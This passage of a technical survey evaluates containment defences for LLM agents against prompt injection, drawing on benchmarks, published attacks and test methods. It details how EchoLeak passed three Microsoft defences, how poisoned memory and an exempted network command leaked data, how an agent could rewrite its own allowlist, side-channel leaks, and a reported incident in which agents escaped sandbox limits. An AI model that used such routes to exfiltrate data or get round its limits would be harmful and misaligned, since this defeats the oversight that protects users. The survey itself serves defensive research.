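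Better permission requests might help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether an action can be undone. In a 16-person study of ConLeash, participants gave lasting permissions with a limited scope 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones in the ordinary interface. Limiting the scope should reduce the harm from a careless approval, but the study doesn't show that people would spot an attack.

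Automated review did much better than people on the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, blocking 89% of them. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having a person check the commands it allowed would have helped very little. But the reviewer is a model, and an attacker may be able to fool it. Any action that must never happen should therefore be blocked by a fixed rule that neither the user nor a model can override. Designers estimating what an attacker could do should assume that the user will approve whatever the agent requests.

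### Paths the monitor doesn't cover

Even good rules fail if some actions never reach the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real agents and identifies which established security principles each one violated. Most violated more than one.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data doesn't reach places the policy forbids | 11 |
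| Least privilege | Each component has only the access its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers can't alter the trusted base | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design accounts for people's mistakes | 2 |

These counts are rough. For example, the paper's summary leaves out a least-privilege failure that its discussion of the attack on ChatGPT's memory includes. The counts also don't show how common each failure is, because ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger.

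Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory made the macOS app send all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. ChatGPT treated its memories as a trusted record of the user's preferences, but outside text could change them, so this part of the trusted base wasn't tamper-resistant. Labelling each memory with its source would have addressed this problem. The app could also contact any server, which restricting its connections would have addressed.

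Claude Code had the opposite problem. It had a sensible check, asking for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted a common command for testing network connections. Text hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and leak them through that command. The paper classes this as a failure of least privilege and information flow. A list of safe commands is fragile because someone has to think of every side effect of every command. Blocking unapproved connections at the network level would cover commands nobody had thought about, provided it also covered the lookups computers make to find a server's address.

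Some agents can change their own limits. Amp, a coding agent, could edit the settings file that listed which commands it could run without asking, so an injected instruction could make it add commands to the list. Keeping such files where the agent can't write to them prevents this.

### How EchoLeak got past three defences

EchoLeak shows how an attack can get through several partial checks in a row. Aim Security found it in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it in detail. An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Microsoft 365 Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the email's instructions and leaked confidential data, all without the employee having to click on anything.

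The attack got past three of Microsoft's defences:

1. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like a request to a human colleague.
2. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
3. The chat window loaded images automatically, but only from approved domains. One of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from other addresses on request, and it passed the data on to the attacker.

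Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

These defences checked the wording of an email, the format of a link and the name of a server, but none checked whether confidential data was about to leave. The attacker found a way around each. Reddy and Gujral's recommendations include better filters and clearer marking of outside text, but adaptive attacks have beaten both kinds of defence in later tests. Their proposal to control access according to where data came from is more promising. If Copilot's answer depends on both an outsider's email and internal files, the chat window shouldn't load anything from an address in that answer, even through an approved server.

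### Side channels

Information can also leak through a side channel, which is something that nobody thought of as output, such as how long a program takes or whether it finishes. For example, an agent might open a public web page once for every overdue bill in a private file. None of its requests contains private data, but anyone who can count the visits learns how many bills are overdue.

CaMeL's designers found side channels in their own system and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, demonstrated two that work. In one, a visible action depends indirectly on a secret. In the other, the attacker triggers an error, and whether the program stops reveals something about the secret. The designers also discuss timing leaks, which their software reduces.

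Stricter tracking, as in LLMbda, can close some of these channels, but whether a program finishes can still leak information. Garby and colleagues point out that FIDES deliberately doesn't track how secrets affect which steps the agent takes, which keeps it usable. Limiting how often an attacker can trigger a run would slow the leak of a long secret, but it would do little for the clinic, where the whole secret can be a single bit.

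### Whether capable models will defeat any limit

The mid-2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face strengthened the objection that a capable enough model will escape any sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the limits in that incident were not fully enforced.

According to the paper, engineers can also inspect explicit rules and tighten them with predictable results. As long as enforcement works, removing a permission never allows something that the old rules forbade. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because it may fix one weakness and introduce another.

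The reply is correct that the incident doesn't show containment is impossible. But after any escape, someone can point to a missing check, so the same reply could be made however many agents escaped. The practical question is whether engineers can find the missing checks before an agent does.

Whether containment holds depends mostly on how much has to work correctly. The shop's refund cap holds if a short piece of code in the payment service works and there is no other way to pay out money. Engineers can test that thoroughly, and even a very capable model has little to attack if it can only request refunds. A general-purpose coding agent is much harder to contain because it can run its own programs. Its limits depend on an operating system and often on large shared services, any of which may have unknown flaws. The paper acknowledges that containment is difficult to build and validate when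 it relies on such services. People found the opening used in EchoLeak, an approved service that forwarded requests, and models that can search for such openings with little effort will probably find more.

Even when the limits hold, a more capable model that has been compromised by prompt injection can do more harm, because it can produce more convincing falsehoods and find more damaging combinations of permitted actions. Better enforcement doesn't prevent this, but narrower permissions reduce it.

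The objection is therefore weak against a narrow agent with a small trusted base, but strong against a general-purpose agent on shared infrastructure. Anyone running the latter should plan for it to escape its sandbox, for instance by keeping backups and important passwords on systems it still couldn't reach.

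## What tests and deployments of containment have shown

Containment should work best for a narrow agent with a few well-defined tools, and published tests mostly support this. On simple office and banking tasks, the leading designs stop nearly all the attacks researchers have tried. On longer tasks that force an agent to change its plan, two of these designs also block most or all legitimate work. For agents that can use a command line, a large test showed no measurable benefit, although the way attacks were counted may have hidden one. Companies have started to release these designs, so far mainly as experimental options.

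### How AgentDojo counts successes

Many of the scores come from the benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It covers office, Slack, travel and banking tasks, with attacks such as a bill containing instructions to pay the attacker too.

The original version pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and banking has 16 and 9. That gives

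$$40\times 6+21\times 5+20\times 7+16\times 9=629$$

security cases. The attack success rate is a share of these cases, and utility is a share of the 97 user tasks. Ordinary code judges both, mostly by comparing the simulated accounts and mailboxes before and after each run, so injected text can't fool the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 cases in AgentDojo, so the rates in two papers may not cover the same attacks.

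The standard attack is a crude message telling the agent that it must do the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, and designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add adaptive attacks in addition to this one. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the headline results for containment systems still come mostly from fixed attacks. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had earned their good scores in the same way.

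Newer models also resist more attacks on their own, which leaves fewer for a containment system to stop. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that an existing automated attack succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while a new adaptive attacker, allowed 25 queries to the model, succeeded in 6. If a model already resists almost every attack, adding a monitor can't improve the score much, so the most informative results on containment come from older models such as GPT-4o.

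### Scores for CaMeL, Progent and FIDES

Three systems described earlier have AgentDojo results published by their designers. CaMeL fixes a program before reading anything untrusted, Progent checks each tool call against a policy, and FIDES labels data and hides untrusted parts from the planning model. The CaMeL figures below are its designers' results as reported by Narisetty and colleagues. The FIDES utility figures are averages over the four settings.

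| System | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | None of the kinds it is meant to stop | 77%, against 84% without it |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 1.0% of cases, against 39.9% without it | About as many as without it |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | None, against 152 without it | 50%, against 84% without it |

Each system in these rows stopped nearly all the attacks in its own test, but the results can't be used to rank the systems because the models, attacks and policies differ. The drawbacks varied much more. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and FIDES failed at many tasks that an ordinary agent could do.

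Costa and colleagues describe the FIDES result more favourably, as an 8% gain in completed tasks. They are comparing FIDES with an ordinary agent under the same policy checks, which would be the right comparison for a company that has already decided to enforce the policy. A company still deciding whether to enforce it would want to see the undefended agent too:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
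|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

About two thirds of the loss appears even with the checks off, so that part comes from GPT-4o's trouble with hidden variables. The model sometimes mixed up their names or failed to query a quarantined model about their contents. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, did much better. With the checks off, it completed only 6.3% fewer tasks with FIDES than as an ordinary agent. With the checks on, it scored 68% on the travel tasks, compared with GPT-4o's 41%. Current models would probably lose even less.

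A better model can't complete tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the agent has read the file, the FIDES policy blocks most banking actions, including the legitimate ones.

### What the near-zero scores leave out

Costa and colleagues gave FIDES nearly ideal labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could arrive. This fairly tests whether the checks work once the labels are right. Developers labelling a real company's data don't know which attacks will come, and the test doesn't measure how often they would fail to mark untrusted data.

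AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. The researchers reviewed these cases by hand and concluded that none was a real success. They rejected a case if the tool call had been blocked, if the policy allowed the action (such as a Slack message with no link in it), or if the attack changed only some text. Shi and colleagues made similar adjustments for Progent. They corrected cases in which AgentDojo had counted blocked calls as successes, and left out two attacks that steer the agent toward a different hotel, arguing that someone who controls the hotel listings could just change them.

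Excluding blocked calls is clearly right, since they do no harm. The other exclusions follow from what the systems are designed to do, but a traveller whose agent books the attacker's hotel is still worse off. The near-zero scores therefore mean that attackers almost never got the agent to do something its policy was meant to forbid.

On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed, so the model writing the policy allowed them. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped them all. On AgentDojo, the rate also fell from 1.0% to zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it. Real users are unlikely to be as careful, given how many of Anthropic's testers approved an obviously dangerous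 command.

Shi and colleagues also found that Progent lowers the success rate of attacks even on models that already resist injections fairly well. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. For Meta SecAlign, the Llama model trained to resist injections, the rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. These results support using containment and model resistance together, at least against fixed attacks.

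### An adaptive attack on Progent

An attacker who knows how Progent works would target the model that updates its policy, because that model reads untrusted tool results. Shi and colleagues tested three such attacks. One injection told the model to allow all tools, and another added a reminder to permit whatever the attack needed. The third attack used AgentVigil, a program that automatically searches for injections that work. Although the researchers again approved every expansion of the policy automatically, the attack success rate rose only slightly.

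In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated this kind of test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote Progent's policies. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with every attacker's goal, and ran the study three times. Their adaptive attack tried to get the model to allow the malicious action when updating the policies, by describing it as a harmless, already authorised step that the task required.

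| Attack success rate | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The results varied little between runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the sixfold fall from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack's 2.6% is harder to interpret, because an adaptive attack shouldn't do worse than the standard one. An attacker who had both could use whichever worked better, which in this test would be the adaptive attack for banking and the standard one for Slack, for an average of about 4.8%.

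Narisetty and colleagues think their attack was weak because it had to influence both the agent and the updating model. Politer wording may have made the updating model more likely to allow the action, but it also made the agent less likely to attempt it. When the agent ignored the injection, the monitor was not tested. The researchers also used a single attack template and did not refine it after it failed. They did not try an attack that used only tools the policy already allowed, but they name this as their next experiment.

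The workspace results don't show whether Progent improves security, since no attack worked there even without it. In the one case the researchers checked, the model had read an instruction hidden in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question. Although Progent had no successful attacks to prevent, it cut the share of workspace tasks completed under attack from 56.3% to 28.5%.

Across the three settings, utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and to 25.8% with the adaptive attack. The defended agent also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task, because a model reviewed the policy after each tool call. The loss of utility is much larger than Shi and colleagues found with GPT-4o, and much of it may have occurred because the small model wrote poor policies.

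*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets, learning from each reply. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that worked throughout was a filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

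By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.02% for similar attempts. But the testers had planted the secrets, so a filter could be told what to look for. A filter that recognises every confidential sentence in a mailbox, in any wording, would be much harder to write.

### When the agent has a command line

AgentDojo's tools have names and separate arguments, so a rule can allow the agent to send email only to Alice. A coding agent, by contrast, can often run any command. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind on 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and configuring servers, with 56 attacks hidden in files, program output and other material the agents read. Each agent ran commands on an isolated computer. Across 19 models with no added defence, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average.

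The researchers then tried rules based on CaMeL and Progent with five of the models. Neither system works on free-form commands, so they wrote their own versions. The Progent version broke each command into the programs it would run and the places it would send data, then checked these against a list derived from the user's task. The CaMeL version kept the idea of a data policy that untrusted text can't change, but left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. These are the attack success rates for 20 of the attacks, from about 200 runs for each figure:

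| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style rules | Progent-style rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

None of the reductions exceeds the margin of error. The only clear change is an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent-style rules. That model's low rate in the main test came from runs that stopped early at a cost limit, so its baseline here may be unreliable too.

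By contrast, training the model made attacks less successful. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time against an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 11.5% of the time against the version trained with SecAlign. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the rate fell from 29.6% to 7.8%.

Much of this seemingly strong evidence against containment may come from the scoring. A language model read a record of each run and counted the agent as compromised if it acted on the injection even partially. When a rule blocked a command, the software replaced it with a harmless one, but the record could still show the agent adopting the attacker's goal. An agent that was fooled and then contained could therefore count as a success for the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues also used code to check for actual damage, such as altered credentials, but they don't report its results for the CaMeL and Progent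 versions. Their figures mainly show that the rules didn't make the models harder to fool, which such rules aren't meant to do.

Rules will probably also work less well on a command line, because one short script can do the work of ten separate tools, and there are endless ways to write it.

The 20 attacks were also hard for this kind of rule to stop. Many tried to get the agent to make small edits to the project's own files, such as switching to a library version with a known flaw or changing a build script so that it continues after an error. An agent meant to edit the project needs permission to edit those files, and a rule about which programs it may run can't separate good edits from bad ones. None of the 20 attacks tried to steal data, the harm that limits on outgoing data are best suited to prevent.

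The rules made the agents less useful. GPT-4o-mini completed 54.0% of tasks without them, 31.5% with the CaMeL-style rules and 17.0% with the Progent-style rules. The researchers limit their conclusions to their own adaptations. A sandbox that restricts files and network connections might well have worked better and reduced task completion less.

SecAlign succeeded against fixed attacks, but an adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues easily beat Meta SecAlign, so that success doesn't show that training is the better approach.

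The software around the model also seems to matter. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded on the bare command line and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex, which offer more structured tools. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. Some of that drop is expected because the researchers replayed only successes, but the result is still a reason for companies to test the agent product they will use.

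### When the task changes halfway

Few of AgentDojo's tasks require a change of plan, so *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks in which planning in advance doesn't work. The agent shops, manages code repositories and handles everyday chores, taking about seven steps per task, twice AgentDojo's average. Every task contains at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first.

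They paired the tasks with attacks to make 560 cases and tested ten defences. These are some of the results with GPT-4o, except that SecAlign is a model of its own:

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard, an injection classifier | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 9.0% |

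CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four main models. It writes its program from the user's request, so the program has no step for logging in when the checkout page requires it. CaMeL's perfect security score here doesn't show that it can work securely, because an agent that was switched off would score the same.

Progent can change its policy during a task, but its model struggled to choose permissions for about 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo. Its mistakes accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 25.0% of tasks, more than with GPT-4o but half the undefended agent's rate. DRIFT also starts from a plan but uses a model to judge whether to allow departures from it. It preserved more of the agent's usefulness.

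The classifier, by contrast, failed because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones and removed both. A defence that ignores every instruction in outside text looks good on AgentDojo, where such instructions are rarely helpful.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences are far from ready for real use is too sweeping for narrow agents, because every one of their 60 tasks requires a change of plan. Most real jobs fall somewhere between those tasks and AgentDojo's. The researchers also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, because runs otherwise stalled, so an agent with a user on hand might complete more tasks. But the result is serious for anyone who wants a general assistant to work unattended, since such work often involves unexpected steps.

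AgentDyn is better evidence about usefulness than about security. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, and they used older models for their main results because newer ones have probably seen the standard attack in training. Their attacks are more realistic than AgentDojo's in one way. In AgentDojo, an injection can appear in the main text of a website belonging to the user's friend Dora, who would have no reason to put it there. AgentDyn puts it in an advertisement on her site, a space that an attacker could buy.

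Neither AgentDyn nor INFUSE tested FIDES. FIDES would probably do better than CaMeL on tasks that change along the way, because its planning model chooses one step at a time. But a checkout page's instruction to log in would still be untrusted, and following it could block later actions that require trusted data.

### What companies have released

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES, which began as research, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft calls the feature experimental, and developers have to turn it on and label their own data sources. It recommends FIDES for agents that read outside content and have access to powerful tools, but suggests leaving it out of early prototypes, where labelling would slow developers down.

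A second version is in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, where users can turn it on with an experimental setting. Microsoft writes that this version enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools so far. Tools from other companies usually supply no labels, so Microsoft also published a gateway that adds them before the tools' output reaches the agent. For each new tool, a developer has to describe its output, write a function that works out the labels, and write or choose a policy.

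That is a lot of work for an agent with dozens of tools. As a shortcut, Microsoft suggests using the descriptions that tool makers already attach, which can state whether a tool only reads data and whether it connects to the outside world. The agent could then run a read-only tool with no outside connection without asking anyone. But the descriptions would become part of the trusted base, and a wrong or dishonest one would create a vulnerability.

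The labels for GitHub's tools involve a similar compromise. They mark files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This is sensible if only colleagues can write to a private repository. But an employee might paste a customer's bug report into a private issue, and the agent would then trust the customer's text.

Neither Microsoft announcement gives the number of FIDES users or describes a real attack that FIDES blocked, so the release doesn't show that the feature is widely used or that it has stopped an attacker. The examples in the announcements are worked demonstrations, including one based on an attack that researchers had carried out on coding assistants. They show how the checks should respond, but not how often developers label their data correctly or users approve a blocked action anyway.

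Other safeguards, such as OpenAI's check on web addresses and Claude Code's auto mode, probably reach far more people. But auto mode relies on models, so its popularity provides little evidence about fixed rules. Auto mode kept an internal report off a public site, although no attacker was involved.

Public evidence of fixed rules stopping real attackers may be scarce even if they often do. A blocked action harms nobody, and the company may not notice it or have reason to announce it. FIDES records its labels and decisions for each tool call, so companies that use it could look for cases where untrusted text led the agent to attempt a forbidden action.

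## What evidence would show that containment works

A log of blocked actions shows that a monitor stopped some attacks, but not that it will stop the next one. Testing has the same limit. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) describes the purpose of testing as refuting the hypothesis that a system meets a requirement. A single leaked password would refute the claim that an agent is secure, which even a million clean runs can't prove.

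### Claims that evidence can refute

Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that many common security claims cannot be refuted by any evidence. A secure system has to avoid bad outcomes for as long as anyone uses it, and nobody can observe that in advance. To refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, a critic would need to find a system that is secure without it, but could never observe that the system is secure.

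Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, because someone might guess it tomorrow.

Claims that a measure "improves" security often cannot be disproved. Lifeboats make no visible difference to passengers unless the ship sinks, and a defender of any security measure can likewise explain away a lack of visible benefit. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. Otherwise, people can keep adding defences in response to new attacks, with no evidence that could justify removing one or show which matter most.

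One successful attack refutes a claim that a measure is sufficient. For example, a single unapproved email would disprove the claim "This monitor prevents the assistant from sending unapproved email." "Our agent protects sensitive data from ordinary attackers" is much harder to refute, because after a leak the company could say that the data wasn't sensitive or that the attacker wasn't ordinary. A containment claim is therefore testable if it names definite forbidden outcomes. A testable claim can still be false, but it becomes more credible when it survives tests that would probably have exposed a flaw.

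Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) argue in *Practicing a Science of Security* that this focus on refutation is too narrow. They say that philosophers of science have largely moved past it, and that it matters more how people design reliable observations and explain what they see. They recommend evaluating explanations in many ways. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, accept that people can disagree about what counts as a refutation, but still think that stating in advance what evidence would refute a vague claim forces people to make it precise.

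Anyone who claims that containment works should say what evidence would refute the claim, but someone also has to examine how each apparent refutation happened. For example, Garby and colleagues describe a run that AgentDojo wrongly scored as a successful attack on CaMeL. The agent had only quoted some hotel reviews word for word, and the quotation triggered the benchmark's text-matching check.

### A model that always obeys the attacker

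The most direct test of containment is to replace the agent's model with one that does whatever the attacker wants, then check whether any forbidden outcome occurs. A real model may resist most attacks before they reach the monitor. If it follows 0.2% of injections, a thousand attacks test the monitor only about twice.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) describes such a test, run in a simulated workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools, including some that change equipment settings. The simulated model followed every injection and attempted every variation of every attack in a library. A separate program determined the outcome of each run from its effects, without using any information from the defence. The researchers also rated each action's severity, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for sending out confidential data, and counted ratings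 of 8 or more as severe.

| Defence | Runs with an unauthorised effect | Runs with a severe effect | Average worst severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompt, marked text and a classifier | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Human approval without a monitor | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| List of allowed tools | 92% | 62% | 7.1 |
| Careful checks on each call's arguments | 62% | 8% | 2.9 |
| Permissions limited to the user's task | 23% | 0% | 0.7 |

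The human reviewer in this test was also simulated. The model could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake, so a test of approvals should allow repeated requests.

Even the strictest monitor let through false statements in reports the agent was allowed to write and phishing links in emails it was allowed to send. The average severity is useful here because the success rate counts a false report and a stolen database equally.

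The test also has to vary the details of each request. An attacker might use an address that ends like an approved one, or a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, a carelessly written monitor allowed 18 of the 33 variations that would have worked without a defence, a careful one allowed 6 and the strictest allowed 1. But when the researchers used a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, and fixed attacks, the careless and careful monitors looked equally good because the attacks didn't exploit the difference between them. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time against the careless monitor and 22% against the careful one.

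Testing with a model that always obeys injected instructions removes the uncertainty about whether an attack will fool the agent, but it covers only the attacks in the test library. Unlike OpenAI's agents, such a model won't search for an unknown route to the internet. Testers should therefore also give a highly capable model an isolated copy of the system and ask it to break the limits.

### Attackers who know the rules

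*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) points out that if a policy is sound and fixed in advance, even an attacker who knows it can only steer the agent among permitted actions. Testers can find out how much harm this allows by giving attackers the policy and asking them to use only permitted actions. If the attackers cause a forbidden outcome, the containment claim is false. If they cause serious harm without causing a forbidden outcome, the claim may be true, but the policy is missing a rule. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, notes that a monitor can't enforce a missing rule, but an independent check of the task can reveal the gap.

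People other than the designers should test containment, since designers tend to test the attacks they already had in mind. AdaCore's *Guidelines and Considerations* quotes an aircraft security standard that calls for a similar practice, "refutation", which is a set of activities independent of the ordinary analysis that provides evidence that the design prevents an unwanted behaviour.

Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for adaptive tests of containment in June 2026. The targets are defences that other researchers can run, such as Progent and CaMeL, on the AgentDojo and ASB benchmarks. The attacker knows the policy and tries four approaches:

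- revising injected text repeatedly to get past the monitor;
- making untrusted data look trusted, where an attacker can influence its labels;
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action;
- looking for side channels.

The testers measure how often attacks succeed and how often the monitor misses a forbidden action. They also compare the agent's usefulness with that of an undefended agent, count how often it asks the user for approval, and measure how much extra computing the monitor needs. If a strong attacker almost never succeeded, Narisetty and colleagues would treat that as evidence that containment is better than the model-based defences that adaptive attacks broke. If attacks succeeded often, they would conclude that the field was repeating its earlier mistake.

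This is a sensible plan, but it doesn't define "near-zero" or "strong". A critic could dismiss any failed attack as too weak, and a defender could count a 3% success rate as near-zero. Anyone using the plan should define both terms in advance, for example by specifying the attackers' time, number of attempts and access. The researchers' own test of Progent covered only a small part of the plan.

An attacker can adapt with very little feedback, for instance by counting payments into their own account. In the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, the injection classifier PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but adaptive attacks weakened all of them except Progent. This is encouraging for explicit rules, but the attacker didn't know which defence was in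 place, so the benchmark didn't test Progent against someone who had read its policy.

### Checking every path and every assumption

Attack tests can miss a route that nobody thought to try. Auditors instead start by listing everything in the system that can read the user's data or affect the outside world, including tools, stored passwords, network connections, memory and automatic previews. For each one, they find the check that controls it and then try to get around that check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the checks to be in different places, such as a network gateway and a tool server, as long as they leave no gap.

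An audit can show that every listed path has a working check, but not that the list is complete. If auditors had listed only the commands Claude Code could run without approval, they might well have judged the network-testing command safe, because it doesn't look like a way to send files. Testers can also put a distinctive fake secret in the agent's files and watch for it in all outgoing traffic, including the lookups that find a server's address.

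Proofs need testing too. Herley and van Oorschot stress that only observation can show whether a mathematical description fits the world. For example, Newton's formula for a falling object leaves out air resistance, which is reasonable for a brick but not for a feather.

Relying on the fence theorem or similar results therefore requires evidence that their assumptions hold in the running system. Some assumptions are easy to check. For example, if a proof treats the calendar as trusted, a tester can send an invitation from outside and see whether it appears there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* makes an assumption that is easy to overlook, that the monitor decides one request at a time, and *Agenra* makes a similar one. Many agents make several tool calls at once, so testers should try two simultaneous payments that are each within a spending limit but together exceed it.

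A formal model can also suggest what to test. In Dongol's example, a bill contains an instruction to make an extra payment. The plan pays only once, so seeing two payments refutes the integrity claim, and nobody has to judge whether either payment looks suspicious.

### Making sure a useless agent doesn't pass

A monitor that blocks everything would pass all these security tests, so testers also need to measure whether the agent can still do ordinary work. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) does this by pairing every attack with a harmless version that has the same user request and permitted content. One test plants an instruction in a document the agent has to summarise. Another places a different customer's secret among the records the agent retrieves. In a third, a tool's output includes an instruction to use a forbidden tool.

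Let $V_1$ be the share of attacked runs with a violation, and $V_0$ the share of harmless runs with the same violation. The attacker's advantage is

$$V_1 - V_0.$$

Subtracting $V_0$ removes violations the model would have committed without an attack. The harmless runs also show whether an agent avoids attacks by refusing to work.

Alpay and Alpay also record whether the defence removed the forbidden instruction or secret before it reached the model. This shows whether the defence blocked the attack or the model just happened to behave well. They did 576 runs with two very small models. Marking untrusted text left every forbidden item visible to the model, and violations occurred in 43.8% of attacked runs, compared with 37.5% with no defence. Combining filters with access limits removed every forbidden item and prevented every violation, while the ordinary usefulness score fell slightly,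 from 0.361 to 0.335.

The design of this experiment is more valuable than its numerical results. It used only eight attacks of each kind, none of them adaptive, and the checker looked for exact markers in the model's output. The researchers acknowledge that a violation proves the agent is insecure in that test, but a clean run doesn't establish that it is secure, because the agent could have paraphrased the secret, which the checker would miss.

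Testers should also decide in advance how much lost usefulness they will accept. Aljumaily and colleagues set a limit of 10 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B completed 99% of ordinary tasks both with and without their strictest monitor. A smaller model improved from 50% to 71% because the monitor blocked the model's own mistakes.

### What companies would have to record

Field data can show how an agent fares with real users and attackers, but only if it separates three things. Let $N$ be the number of attempted attacks, $s$ the share that fool the model, and $h$ the share of those that cause a forbidden outcome. The expected number of forbidden outcomes is

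$$N \times s \times h.$$

A claim that a system contains a fooled model is about $h$, the chance that a fooled model causes harm. Evidence that the model resists injection only bears on $s$, the chance that an injection fools it. If a company reports only that nothing bad happened, nobody can tell whether $h$ was low or few attackers tried.

Each quantity is hard to measure:

- **Attempts.** A company can't count attacks it doesn't recognise. It can plant its own harmless test injections among real messages, which gives it a known number of attempts.
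- **Successful injections.** The company needs a record of every action the agent requested, including blocked ones, and of the outside text the model had read. People also need to review a sample of permitted actions, since a fooled agent may use only those.
- **Harm.** *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) counts a violation only when the agent's actions and their effects confirm it. Getting malicious text in front of the agent isn't enough. Nor is a blocked request.

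Behind the strictest monitor, Qwen2.5-7B requested the attacker's action in 84% of 156 attacked runs, and the attacker achieved the goal in 12 of the 156 (7.7%), so $h$ was about 9%. All 12 successes came from one task, in which the attacker wanted the agent to misreport a pressure reading. A company that faced only that attack would have a much higher $h$, so companies should report $h$ separately for each kind of attack.

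A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence when attacks are rare. Herley considers an attack that harms one user in a million each year. He estimates that detecting a defence's effect on it would probably take several years of data on millions of users. At that rate, a company with 10,000 users would expect 0.01 incidents a year, so even with no defence it would have a 99% chance of a year without incidents.

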